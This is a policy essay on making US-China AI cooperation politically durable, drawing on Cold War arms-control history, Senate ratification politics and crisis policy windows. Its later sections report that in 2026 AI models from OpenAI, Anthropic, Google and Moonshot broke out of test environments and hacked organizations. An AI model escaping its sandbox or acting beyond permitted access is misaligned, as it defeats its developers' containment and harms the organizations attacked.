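The two governments could find out whether verification systems work before they promise each other anything. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures. Bucknall and colleagues found that research on verification does little to strengthen a rival, which makes it easier to defend at home.

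An AI version of the 1988 experiment could use models with no commercial value. Each country would train one in an ordinary data center while a visiting team used its own instruments to estimate how much computing the run took. The hosts would then hide a second run, and the visitors would try to find it. Both countries would open a data center at about the same time, without showing each other a frontier model. The tests would also give legislators measured detection rates to replace invented ones like the 0.2 above.

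The experiment would carry some risk because engineers who learn what the instruments miss also learn how to cheat. Daley suggests keeping the methods of sensitive tests secret and publishing the conclusions with their range of uncertainty. The visitors and their equipment might need export licenses. Critics could still object to Chinese technicians in any American data center, though officials could choose one that did no secret work.

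Time is a bigger problem. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley argues that AI needs much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps starting with unofficial or separate national exercises. The governments would also have to agree beforehand on what result would be good enough. Otherwise opponents in either capital could delay the agreement by asking for another trial after every successful one.

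## Winning Congress and both parties

Besides better inspections, a president needs legislators who want a deal to last, because members of Congress who dislike it can always ask for one more test. American presidents have tried to win legislators' support by consulting them early, giving skeptics something they value, sending people with hawkish reputations to make the case, and choosing a legal form that a successor would struggle to undo.

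### What the generals got for the test ban

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, disliked the idea of a nuclear test ban. When Kennedy's treaty reached the Senate in August 1963, they said they could accept it with four safeguards:

1. The United States would run an aggressive program of underground tests, which the treaty allowed.
2. It would keep modern weapons laboratories that could attract and hold good scientists.
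3. It would stay ready to resume tests in the atmosphere quickly if the treaty broke down.
4. It would get better at detecting Soviet violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

Kennedy agreed to all four and confirmed them in a letter to the Senate's leaders, the Democrat Mike Mansfield and the Republican Everett Dirksen. Dirksen, who had hesitated, read the letter to the Senate and backed the treaty. On September 24 the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Twenty-five Republicans voted in favor.

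The safeguards gave the generals programs they wanted and gave cautious senators an answer to the charge that Moscow would pull ahead. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told senators that he would probably have opposed the treaty if the government had not already signed it. If the president had ignored the Chiefs, LeMay would have testified against the treaty.

The safeguards had serious drawbacks. Roughly two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty, all of them underground. The safeguards didn't cause every one of those tests, but they gave the weapons laboratories a claim to federal funding for decades.

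To win over skeptics of AI cooperation, a president could promise better intelligence on Chinese laboratories, more money for government testing, a quick way to end any exchange, and faster development of American models. Skeptics would probably value faster development most, but it could defeat the purpose of cooperating, because companies that rush to release more powerful models make accidents more likely. Spending on intelligence and testing is a much better concession, since it would be useful even if the talks failed.

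### Letting senators watch

Kennedy had invited senators from both parties to the signing in Moscow, but by then the text was final. In 1985 the Senate's leaders, the Republican Bob Dole and the Democrat Robert Byrd, set up the Arms Control Observer Group to involve senators sooner. They did so because the Senate had approved none of the three nuclear treaties that presidents had signed with the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1979. The group's members came from both parties. They traveled to the talks in Geneva, heard from the American negotiators and met Soviet delegates informally, but did not negotiate.

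Negotiators could learn early which terms senators would object to, and senators could learn the subject before voting. In 1988 the Senate approved the next major treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, by 93 votes to 5. The group was not the only reason for the margin, since President Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist would have helped in any case. The group also brought together Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, who later needed each other's help.

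### Aid to an enemy as defense spending

In November 1991, Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed spending up to $1 billion of the American defense budget on aid to the Soviet Union, which was falling apart after the failed coup that August. The proposal failed within weeks. The United States had just been through a recession, and on November 5 Harris Wofford won a Senate election in Pennsylvania by campaigning on domestic problems. Few politicians wanted to explain why the money should go to Soviet citizens rather than Americans.

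Nunn then turned to Lugar. They invited a group of senators to breakfast, where the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter described what could happen to Soviet nuclear weapons if the state that guarded them collapsed. On November 25 the Senate passed a new version by 86 votes to 8.

| | Failed proposal | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Aspin and Nunn, both Democrats | Nunn and Lugar, one from each party |
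| Money | Up to $1 billion from the defense budget | $500 million in the Senate version, $400 million in the final law |
| Main purpose | Food, medicine and help for arms factories to make civilian goods | Guarding, moving and destroying Soviet weapons |
| Result | Withdrawn in mid-November | Law in December |

The money came from the Pentagon's budget in both versions, but its purpose changed, and a senator could now tell voters that each dollar helped destroy weapons that might otherwise hit an American city. William Perry, who later ran the program as defense secretary, called it "defense by other means". The law also directed officials to use American technology and contractors where they could, and it required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to paying part of the cost, allowing checks and obeying arms agreements.

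The Nunn-Lugar program ran in Russia for more than twenty years and through three changes of party in the White House. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads in the former Soviet Union. Support weakened when its managers moved beyond weapons work. In the mid-1990s a Republican Congress stopped them from paying for military officers' housing and for converting arms factories to civilian work. But Congress kept the rest of the program, and Moscow, not Washington, later ended most of the work in Russia.

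The program passed all three tests of political survival, though some of the conditions that helped it don't hold for AI. Destroying a rival's missile weakens the rival, whereas sharing a safety technique may make its AI stronger. Russia also needed the money in the 1990s, and China doesn't. An AI program modeled on this one would spend its budget mainly on American testers, secure rooms and verification equipment. A Chinese laboratory would take part, but little if any of the money would go to Beijing, so critics would find it harder to attack the program as a payment to China.

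### Nine votes for New START

New START, which President Obama signed with Russia in April 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the Republicans' chief negotiator on the treaty, wanted more money for the aging American weapons complex. In May the administration pledged $80 billion over ten years, and in November it raised the pledge to more than $85 billion. It also planned to spend over $100 billion on missiles, submarines and bombers.

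Five Republican former secretaries of state, including Henry Kissinger and Colin Powell, published an article in favor of the treaty. The serving military leaders supported it too. The former secretaries could protect Republican senators from accusations of weakness, which a Democratic president's staff could not have done.

The timing of the vote also mattered. Democrats had lost seats in the November elections, but the old Senate was still sitting. It had 58 Democrats and allies, so with everyone present Obama needed nine Republicans. In January he would have needed 14. On December 22 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favor, though Kyl voted against it in the end.

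So the pledge did not win the vote of the senator who had bargained hardest for it, although it probably made it easier for his colleagues to vote yes. When budget cuts threatened the promised money in 2011, Representative Mike Turner, an Ohio Republican, proposed a law to delay the treaty's reductions until the funding came through. If a side payment takes ten years to deliver, opponents can accuse the government of breaking its word at any point during that time.

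### Why hawks can make peace more cheaply

People often say that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have opened relations with communist China in 1972. In *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), the economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi argued that voters know less than the president about whether a deal is good, so they judge it partly by who signed it. If a president who usually distrusts the rival accepts a deal, the terms are probably good, but voters learn much less when a president who likes every deal accepts one.

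Suppose that half of all possible deals are good for the United States. A president would sign a share $g$ of the good ones and a share $b$ of the bad ones. The chance that a signed deal is good is then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{signed}) = \frac{g}{g + b}$$

A hypothetical hawk would sign 60 percent of good deals and 10 percent of bad ones, while a hypothetical dove would sign every good deal and 80 percent of bad ones. If good and bad deals are equally common, voters who know these rates should think a deal has an 86 percent chance of being good if the hawk signed it, but only a 56 percent chance if the dove did. The hawk also turns down 40 percent of the good deals, but voters never see those.

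In survey experiments for *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks described a president to some Americans as a hawk and to others as a dove, and varied whether the president tried to reconcile with a foreign adversary. People judged hawks who made peace more favorably than doves who did the same. They had more confidence in the hawk's policy and came to see the hawk as a moderate. The hawk's advantage lasted even when the attempt failed, which matters for any deal that has to survive a scandal. The presidents were imaginary, though, and respondents did not hear weeks of attacks from the other party.

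*The Ratification Premium* (2018), by Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz, applies the argument to Senate ratification of arms control treaties. A dovish president needs a hawkish senator's endorsement to reassure the public. The senator knows this and can ask for more in return, usually more spending on weapons. A hawkish president needs the endorsement less and can refuse large demands. The "premium" is the extra concession a dove has to make. It differs from an audience cost, which is what leaders lose at home when they back down from a public threat or promise.

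Senate votes on major nuclear treaties fit the pattern.

| Treaty and year of vote | President | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Kennedy, Democrat | 80–19 |
| Missile defense limits, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | 88–2 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | Reagan, Republican | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | George H.W. Bush, Republican | 93–6 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Clinton, Democrat | 48–51 (rejected) |
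| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush, Republican | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | 71–26 |

Party loyalty, rather than hawkish credibility, could explain the pattern in the table. Most Democrats vote for arms control whoever is president, while Republicans are readier to do so when their own president asks. The treaties also differed greatly in what they required. And Nixon had to make concessions too, since his defense secretary linked support for the 1972 agreements to faster work on a new submarine and a new bomber. Still, under both explanations, a Republican president should need fewer concessions than a Democrat to get a deal with a rival through Congress.

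Trump, however, is an unusual hawk, because he has fought trade wars with China but has also approved chip sales and praised Xi. Suppose voters think he would sign 60 percent of good AI deals, like the hawk above, but also half of the bad ones if China offered enough in trade. The formula then gives 55 percent, about the same as for the dove. Democrats already make this argument. During Xi's visit in September, Senator Ron Wyden said Trump was "giving away the store to China", according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

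### The Iran deal's missing majority

Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a treaty, because he could not have found 67 votes for it in the Senate. Congress insisted on a say anyway. Both parties backed a law to review the deal, which passed by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. But the law put the burden on the deal's opponents. A president needs two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, whereas under this law Congress could stop the deal only by passing a resolution against it. If Obama vetoed the resolution, opponents would need two thirds of both houses to override him.

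The resolution against the deal never reached a final vote in the Senate. In September, 58 senators, including four Democrats, voted to hold one, two fewer than the Senate's rules required. The House rejected a motion to approve the deal by 269 votes to 162. No Republican in either house voted for the deal. It took effect even though a majority in each house had voted against it.

In March 2015, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and 46 colleagues warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" any nuclear agreement that Congress had not approved. A 2015 law that let Congress review the deal required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying. President Trump did so twice in 2017, refused in October of that year, and withdrew the United States from the deal on May 8, 2018.

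International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. But Trump objected mainly that some limits would expire and that the deal left out Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, and evidence of compliance could not resolve those objections.

A deal can also gain a few supporters once it exists. Ed Royce, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the Iran nuclear agreement in 2015 but argued in 2017 that the United States should enforce it strictly. Too few Republicans took this position to keep the United States in the agreement, and none of them had a vote on whether to leave.

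Obama's approach got the Iran nuclear deal adopted but did little to help it last. He needed only 34 senators to sustain his veto, so he had little reason to make concessions to win Republican support, and Republicans had nothing to lose when the deal ended.

### What a successor can undo

A president can withdraw from a treaty even if the Senate approved it by a large majority. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. Donald Trump did the same in 2019 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 to 5. Still, both treaties lasted about thirty years, much longer than the Iran deal.

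The Nunn-Lugar program, by contrast, rested on an American law with a budget and a staff. To end it, a president would have had to persuade Congress to stop funding it, over the opposition of Lugar and the companies doing the work. Congress has also tried to bind presidents directly. A 2023 law prohibits a president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, the Republican who later became Trump's secretary of state, sponsored the law, which no court has tested.

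For AI, a law could name the agency that answers the alert channel, pay for its staff, require a yearly report to Congress, and make a president give reasons before suspending the talks, but it could not force a president to take the talks seriously. An administration opposed to them could leave the posts empty or send junior officials with no instructions. It would probably also argue, as the Justice Department did over the Wolf Amendment, that Congress can't direct diplomacy.

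Even an administration that supports cooperation needs staff to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that American agencies lose many of their leaders every four years. It warns that without offices that can test models, set thresholds and follow up, support from the two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process". What Trump and Xi agreed in September fits that description.

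### Democrats who want talks and fewer chips

Many Democrats want to go further than Trump. On September 18, 2026, a week before the summit, 29 House Democrats wrote to Rubio and Bessent. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the signers asked for shared safety standards and red lines, a permanent crisis channel, joint attention to the spread of dangerous AI to third parties, and contact between the two countries' researchers. Bessent proposed something similar to the crisis channel that weekend, though probably not because of one letter from the minority party.

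Seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump on September 23. They wanted a formal agreement with China on how companies develop, test and use frontier models, with "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in AI development, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), and compared the task to nuclear talks with the Soviet Union.

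No Republican signed either letter, and only about one in seven House Democrats and a little over a third of Democratic senators did. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Semafor in May that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property and that China might not be a trustworthy partner. Andy Kim of New Jersey, a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted to see details.

On the day of the Senate letter, Kim joined Senators Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren at a news conference to demand tighter limits on AI chips. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes Schumer saying that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Warren had also signed the Van Hollen letter. Members of Congress can consistently support both safety talks with China and tighter limits on its access to chips, and this may be the position that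 the most members of both parties could accept. But Democrats who accuse Trump of surrender every time he meets Xi will find it awkward to vote for an agreement the two men reach.

### Republicans on both sides

The most useful Republican statement came from Jim Banks, an Indiana senator who wants the United States to extend its lead over China. In a letter to the administration during Trump's May visit to Beijing, Banks called it "wholly appropriate" for AI to be on the agenda but rejected a "grand bargain" or arms control. Under the test he proposed, it is worth asking China to adopt a policy if the United States should adopt it for its own security even knowing that China may cheat (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026).

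This is nearly the same idea as Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", but from a much more hawkish position. Stronger security for model weights would pass, because it protects American companies whatever China does. Rules that make companies report serious incidents to the government, which Banks raised in the same letter, would also pass. A mutual pause would fail, because a country that paused alone would fall behind. The alert channel would probably pass, as long as sending a warning has little downside for the sender.

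Other Republicans have been friendly to talks in more general terms. James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor in May that there had to be "some dialogue" about the limits on AI. Steve Daines of Montana praised the September summit and Bessent's direct discussions with He Lifeng, but warned against taking China's progress lightly.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supports meetings but expects little from them. On November 10 he said Trump did not need a deal and that the Chinese Communist Party would "love dialogue dialogue dialogue" while carrying on as before, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Speaks at Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation* (2026). Cotton, who organized the Iran letter, is more hostile. Around the May trip he warned against letting economic talks reduce scrutiny of China's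 technological ambitions, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump's China trip highlights bipartisan shift in Washington's approach to Beijing* (2026).

Republicans in Congress had nothing to vote on and said little about the alert channel itself. *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence "hotline" agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported three days before the summit meeting that the decision was Trump's, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Daines praised the talks without singling out the channel, and Kratsios's warning about global governance came from inside the administration rather than Congress. The Republican legislators' near-silence made the channel easy to adopt, but hardly any of them have defended it in public.

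### From Sanders to Bannon

Another group crosses party lines because it fears AI more than it fears China. In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the danger of AI escaping human control. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark joked there about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser and nationalist broadcaster. Some conservative outlets have also published arguments for cooperation. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, urged Trump to use his dealmaking skill to get an AI treaty with Xi.

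The coalition is stronger on regulating American companies than on cooperating with China. Bannon has campaigned against the Chinese Communist Party for years, so he and Sanders could agree that AI companies are reckless and still disagree about a joint laboratory. Members of the coalition could help defeat a company that lobbied against safety rules, but they might not defend a Chinese delegation's visit to California.

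Cotton soon showed how vulnerable such events are. In June he asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on opposition to American data centers, and he pointed out that two of the four speakers on Sanders's panel were affiliates of the Chinese government, according to New Kerala's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026). Any dialogue with Chinese experts is open to the same criticism, because most of them work for state institutions. Lankford or Banks would be a safer host than Sanders, for the reason Cukierman and Tommasi gave.

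The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a better candidate for lasting support. House members started it on November 19, after AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the caucus's 26 founders are Republicans. Its three leaders are Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, who had both signed the September letter on talks with China, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had not.

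The caucus plans to have developers, outside experts and officials brief its members, which is part of what the Observer Group did. But it focuses on domestic AI safety and has no role in the talks. Bessent could easily give it one by inviting a few members from both parties to watch the next round and hear from the American team before each session. The Senate, which would vote on any treaty, has no equivalent group.

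### What is pending in Congress

The prominent bills on AI and China restrict technology. None of them would set up, fund or forbid the AI dialogue.

Two of them are the measures on chip tracking and chipmaking equipment in the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Cotton sponsored the first, and Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the second with Schumer and others. Roll Call reported that AI industry trade groups lobbied against both, but that Anthropic did not. On research, the House bill to make the Wolf Amendment permanent would keep NASA's limits on working with China in place.

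The closest thing to legislation for the channel is a proposal by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. In October she published a plan for AI rules that included a secure line to Beijing modeled on the Cold War hotline to Moscow, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The US and Chinese presidents had agreed on a channel two weeks earlier. Writing it into law would make it harder to abandon, but Cantwell released a framework, not a bill with Republican sponsors.

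Moolenaar made the best case for such a law when discussing export controls. "For continuity between administrations, you actually need acts of Congress," he said in a November interview reproduced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026). The same reasoning applies to an alert channel.

### After the midterms

The Democrats' victory in November gives them more control of the agenda from January. Two days after the election, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China on AI. He argued that neither the Communist Party nor Americans want rogue AI agents hacking their water systems (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026). Democratic committee leaders could then hold hearings on the channel and put money for it into spending bills.

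They could also use hearings to embarrass Trump over China. Moolenaar expects "a lot of investigations" from January, and the new House majority will decide whether the China committee continues. An inquiry into who approved chip sales could easily extend to Bessent, who has also run the AI talks.

The defeat has loosened Trump's hold on some Republicans as well. In September, Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that the party's China hawks would raise concerns but not challenge his deals. By January 2026, private unease about chip sales was growing, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), but most Republicans still avoided public criticism.

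Four House Republicans spoke much more bluntly in a television discussion recorded on December 3. Don Bacon of Nebraska said the party had suffered for acting as a rubber stamp and that Congress had to find out who had approved the Nvidia sales. Turner, who had pressed Obama over New START, complained that the administration was withholding information, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). Bacon and another of the four, Michael McCaul of Texas, did not run for reelection, so they have less to fear from Trump than most of their colleagues. Their complaints were about chips and oversight, not the AI dialogue. But the administration will have trouble getting Congress to trust it on the dialogue if it keeps Congress uninformed about chip sales.

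### Would a Trump deal outlast Trump?

Trump can probably get a modest AI deal with China past his own party while he is president. He doesn't need Congress to vote on a communication channel or an exchange of testing methods, and most Republicans have been reluctant to attack his dealings with Xi. But senators who keep quiet out of loyalty to Trump haven't committed to supporting the deal under the next president. If a Democrat inherited it in 2029, Republicans who had never endorsed it could attack it without political risk, and Senator Tom Cotton could do so without changing his mind.

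Whether a deal survives a change of president depends on its size. A Democratic successor would have good reason to keep the alert channel, since Democrats asked for one before Trump announced it, and might only change the name. A Republican successor would find it cheap to keep and slightly embarrassing to cancel. The channel therefore has a reasonable chance of lasting, unless it is neglected, as Biden's Geneva talks were. An exchange of testing methods is less likely to last, because it needs staff, money and the companies' help every year. Joint research that rests only on a president's word would probably end when that president leaves office, or at the first spy case.

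Going by this history, Congress could improve these odds with a bargain that puts tighter chip controls and a funded safety dialogue in the same defense bill. Hawks would get the permanent controls that Moolenaar wants, Democrats would get talks that no longer depended on Trump, and both parties would have voted for the whole package. The controls would help win support for AI cooperation, as the safeguards did for the test ban, but without speeding up American development.

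Beijing would object and has already criticized the chip bills, but it did not walk away in November when Commerce tightened its rules three days before the Shenzhen summit. The greater obstacle may be the White House, which would have to give up some of its freedom to trade chips for other things. It would also have to brief members of both parties before the text was final, which Kennedy and Obama did only in part. This year's defense bill is too far along for that, so the first realistic chance is the defense bill that the new Congress will write in 2027.

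## Using a crisis as an opening

Congress could not pass that kind of bargain before 2027, and even then many legislators would need a reason to support it. A serious AI accident might give them one. Reformers often count on a crisis window, a short period after a shock when governments can adopt measures that were politically impossible before. But a shock can also end cooperation that was going well, and supporters of AI talks can't control which effect it has.

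### Kingdon's policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of how such openings work. Kingdon, a political scientist, drew on 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy to study why the federal government ignores an idea for years and then suddenly acts on it.

In his account, officials must recognize a problem, somebody must already have a workable proposal, and the political mood must favor action, all at the same time. Specialists might write a good plan for an AI hotline when nobody in power sees a need for one. Officials would see the need if a model then shut down a hospital network, but they might still do nothing during a tariff war with Beijing.

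The opening created by a crisis can close within weeks. Officials may feel they have dealt with the problem, or give up after a first failure. Another story may take over the news, or the people who cared may leave office. If the chance of the opening closing is one in four each month, the chance that it is still there after $n$ months is $0.75^n$, which is 56 percent after two months and 8 percent after nine. Anyone who starts drafting after the crisis will probably finish too late.

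Kingdon also noticed that advocates look for problems they can attach to a proposal they already favor. The same shock can therefore help people with opposite aims, and those who already have a finished text have an advantage. Some policy windows open on schedule, with a new budget, an election or a summit.

### The missile crisis and Chernobyl

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The crisis ended on October 28. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on June 20, 1963, just under eight months later, and the nuclear test ban treaty on August 5.

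Both ideas predated the crisis. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had campaigned for a hotline since 1960, and American diplomats had proposed better emergency communications in April 1962. On August 27, seven weeks before the crisis began, the United States and Britain had proposed a draft ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones.

The crisis made these ideas urgent and strengthened Kennedy at home. His promise to remove American missiles from Turkey was secret, so he seemed to have forced the Soviet Union to back down. His approval rating in Gallup's polls rose from about 61 to 74 percent. He could then begin the reciprocal steps of 1963 with less fear of looking weak.

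A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on April 26, 1986. Moscow told its neighbors nothing. Two days later, a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity, and the Soviet news agency announced an accident only that evening. On September 26, five months after the explosion, the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification. It requires a state to warn others about a nuclear accident if the radiation could endanger people across a border. The convention came into force a month later.

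After Chernobyl, government experts needed only about four weeks to agree on the text of a treaty. They worked so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the same subject in 1985, which governments had not been willing to make binding.

### The spy plane and Afghanistan

On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. President Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev in Paris on May 16, and their negotiators had narrowed their differences over a nuclear test ban. American officials claimed that the plane had been studying the weather, until Khrushchev revealed that he had the pilot. In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed. A test ban took another three years. The domestic political difficulty was at least partly on the Soviet side, since Khrushchev had told his colleagues that he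 could do business with Eisenhower.

President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, on June 18, 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate on the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

The invasion may only have finished off a treaty that was already failing. On December 20, the Senate Armed Services Committee had voted 10 to 0, with seven members abstaining, that SALT II was not in the interest of American security. The invasion also did less damage than it seemed to, because both countries broadly kept to the treaty's limits until 1986.

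### What separated the openings from the closings

| Shock | What followed | Interval | Proposal ready? | How it looked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis, ended October 28, 1962 | Hotline and test ban | 8 and 9 months | Yes | Soviet aggression, then a shared danger |
| Chernobyl, April 26, 1986 | Notification convention | 5 months | Yes | A danger to every country nearby |
| U-2, May 1, 1960 | Collapse of the Paris summit | About 2 weeks | Yes | American aggression, in Moscow's eyes |
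| Afghanistan, late December 1979 | Carter shelved SALT II | About 10 days | Yes, a signed treaty | Soviet aggression |

Negotiators had a proposal ready in all four cases, so readiness can't explain why two shocks led to cooperation and two blocked it. A draft let governments act while the opportunity lasted, but it did not help when one country saw the shock as an attack by the other. The missile crisis fits this pattern less well, because Americans saw Moscow's secret placement of missiles in Cuba as aggression, yet the crisis still led to cooperation, though only after both leaders had been frightened by how close they came to war.

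The closings were also much faster than the openings. One leader can cancel a summit or shelve a treaty alone, but both sides must accept the text of an agreement. Supporters of AI talks should expect to lose months of progress within days.

Studying only the crises that preceded successful treaties makes crises look useful, so we also need to study those that didn't lead to cooperation. Covid-19 endangered every country, and countries already had a binding international duty to report outbreaks. Yet the American and Chinese governments blamed each other, and in July 2020 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. Governments can quickly blame a rival for a shared danger if it starts on the rival's territory and the rival is slow to explain it.

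Cooperation has also followed an act of aggression, contrary to the usual pattern. The Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, 1983, killing 269 people, and Americans saw it as an atrocity. Nearly two years later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan agreed on direct links between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. The failed Soviet coup of 1991, which helped Nunn and Lugar, doesn't fit well as either a shared danger or an act of aggression. With so few cases, the difference between the two kinds of crisis is only a tendency.

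### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, a swarm of OpenAI models broke out of its training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Afterward, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organizations that month, and models from Google and the Chinese company Moonshot also went beyond the limits of their safety tests.

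These incidents looked much more like Chernobyl than like the U-2. No government had ordered them, and both countries' models were involved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models had blocked the company's requests for help defending itself. According to Roytburg, the company used an open Chinese model to fight off the attack.

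The events that followed came close together:

- September 12: Amodei published an essay calling for slower development so that safety work could catch up. Around the same time, other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI could endanger humanity.
- September 18: 29 House Democrats asked for talks with China and a crisis channel.
- September 20: Bessent said he had proposed the alert system to China.
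- September 23: 17 Democratic senators asked Trump for an agreement on frontier models.
- September 24: the bipartisan Problem Solvers Caucus (2026) released a letter asking for closer US-China coordination on testing and incident reporting.
- September 25 and 26: the White House and then the Chinese government announced the channel.

There is direct evidence of influence on the letters. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats quote their letter as citing the researchers' warnings from the week before, and the senators wrote that "safety incidents" showed the danger of unregulated testing. The signers may have wanted talks anyway, but the incidents gave them a reason they could state in public. The third letter is the most interesting politically because one of the two co-chairs who sent it was Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican.

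The evidence for the channel is weaker. The dialogue can't have resulted from the break-ins, because China's foreign ministry had already announced on May 19 that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Chow reported that officials in both countries were already worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, which came out in April. The September summit was also a scheduled window of the kind Kingdon described, because governments need results to announce at summits.

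The break-ins may still have influenced what the two governments announced. In May they had agreed only to talk, but in September they agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is a natural response to a summer of incidents. The governments published only two sentences about the channel and gave no reason for it. Dated drafts or testimony from Bessent's staff could show whether the idea came before July. Until such evidence appears, it is reasonable to say that the break-ins made the channel easier to propose, but not that they caused it.

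### Reasons for suspicion

Trump responded to the September warnings by calling the danger a "hoax". More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's position "the least popular position in America". Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president, saying "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up" and noting that the election was 49 days away.

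Other conservatives suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." The accusation has some basis in economics. Roytburg notes that a few rich companies could most easily meet the demanding rules that Anthropic and OpenAI propose. People with no such interest can best answer the accusation. Delangue opposes concentrating AI in a few companies, and his company was the victim of the July attack, so his account should be harder to dismiss than a warning from the developers.

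Even the Republicans who disagreed with Trump could do little about it that month. The House had gone home until after the midterms, and the Senate was about to leave. In Kingdon's terms, there was a problem to act on, but the political calendar was wrong for legislation. Only the president could act quickly, which helps explain why the result was an executive channel rather than a law.

The US government was also accusing China of theft. On September 8, three agencies, including the National Security Agency, said that six Chinese firms had run "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own on those models' answers. They named DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, and said the Chinese government was probably aware, according to Lim and Kok. China called the accusation groundless. The accusation did not stop Bessent from proposing the alert system twelve days later, but opponents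 could use it in the next crisis. If a Moonshot model broke into an American company, a senator could say that China had stolen the technology and then lost control of it.

### The Nvidia affair

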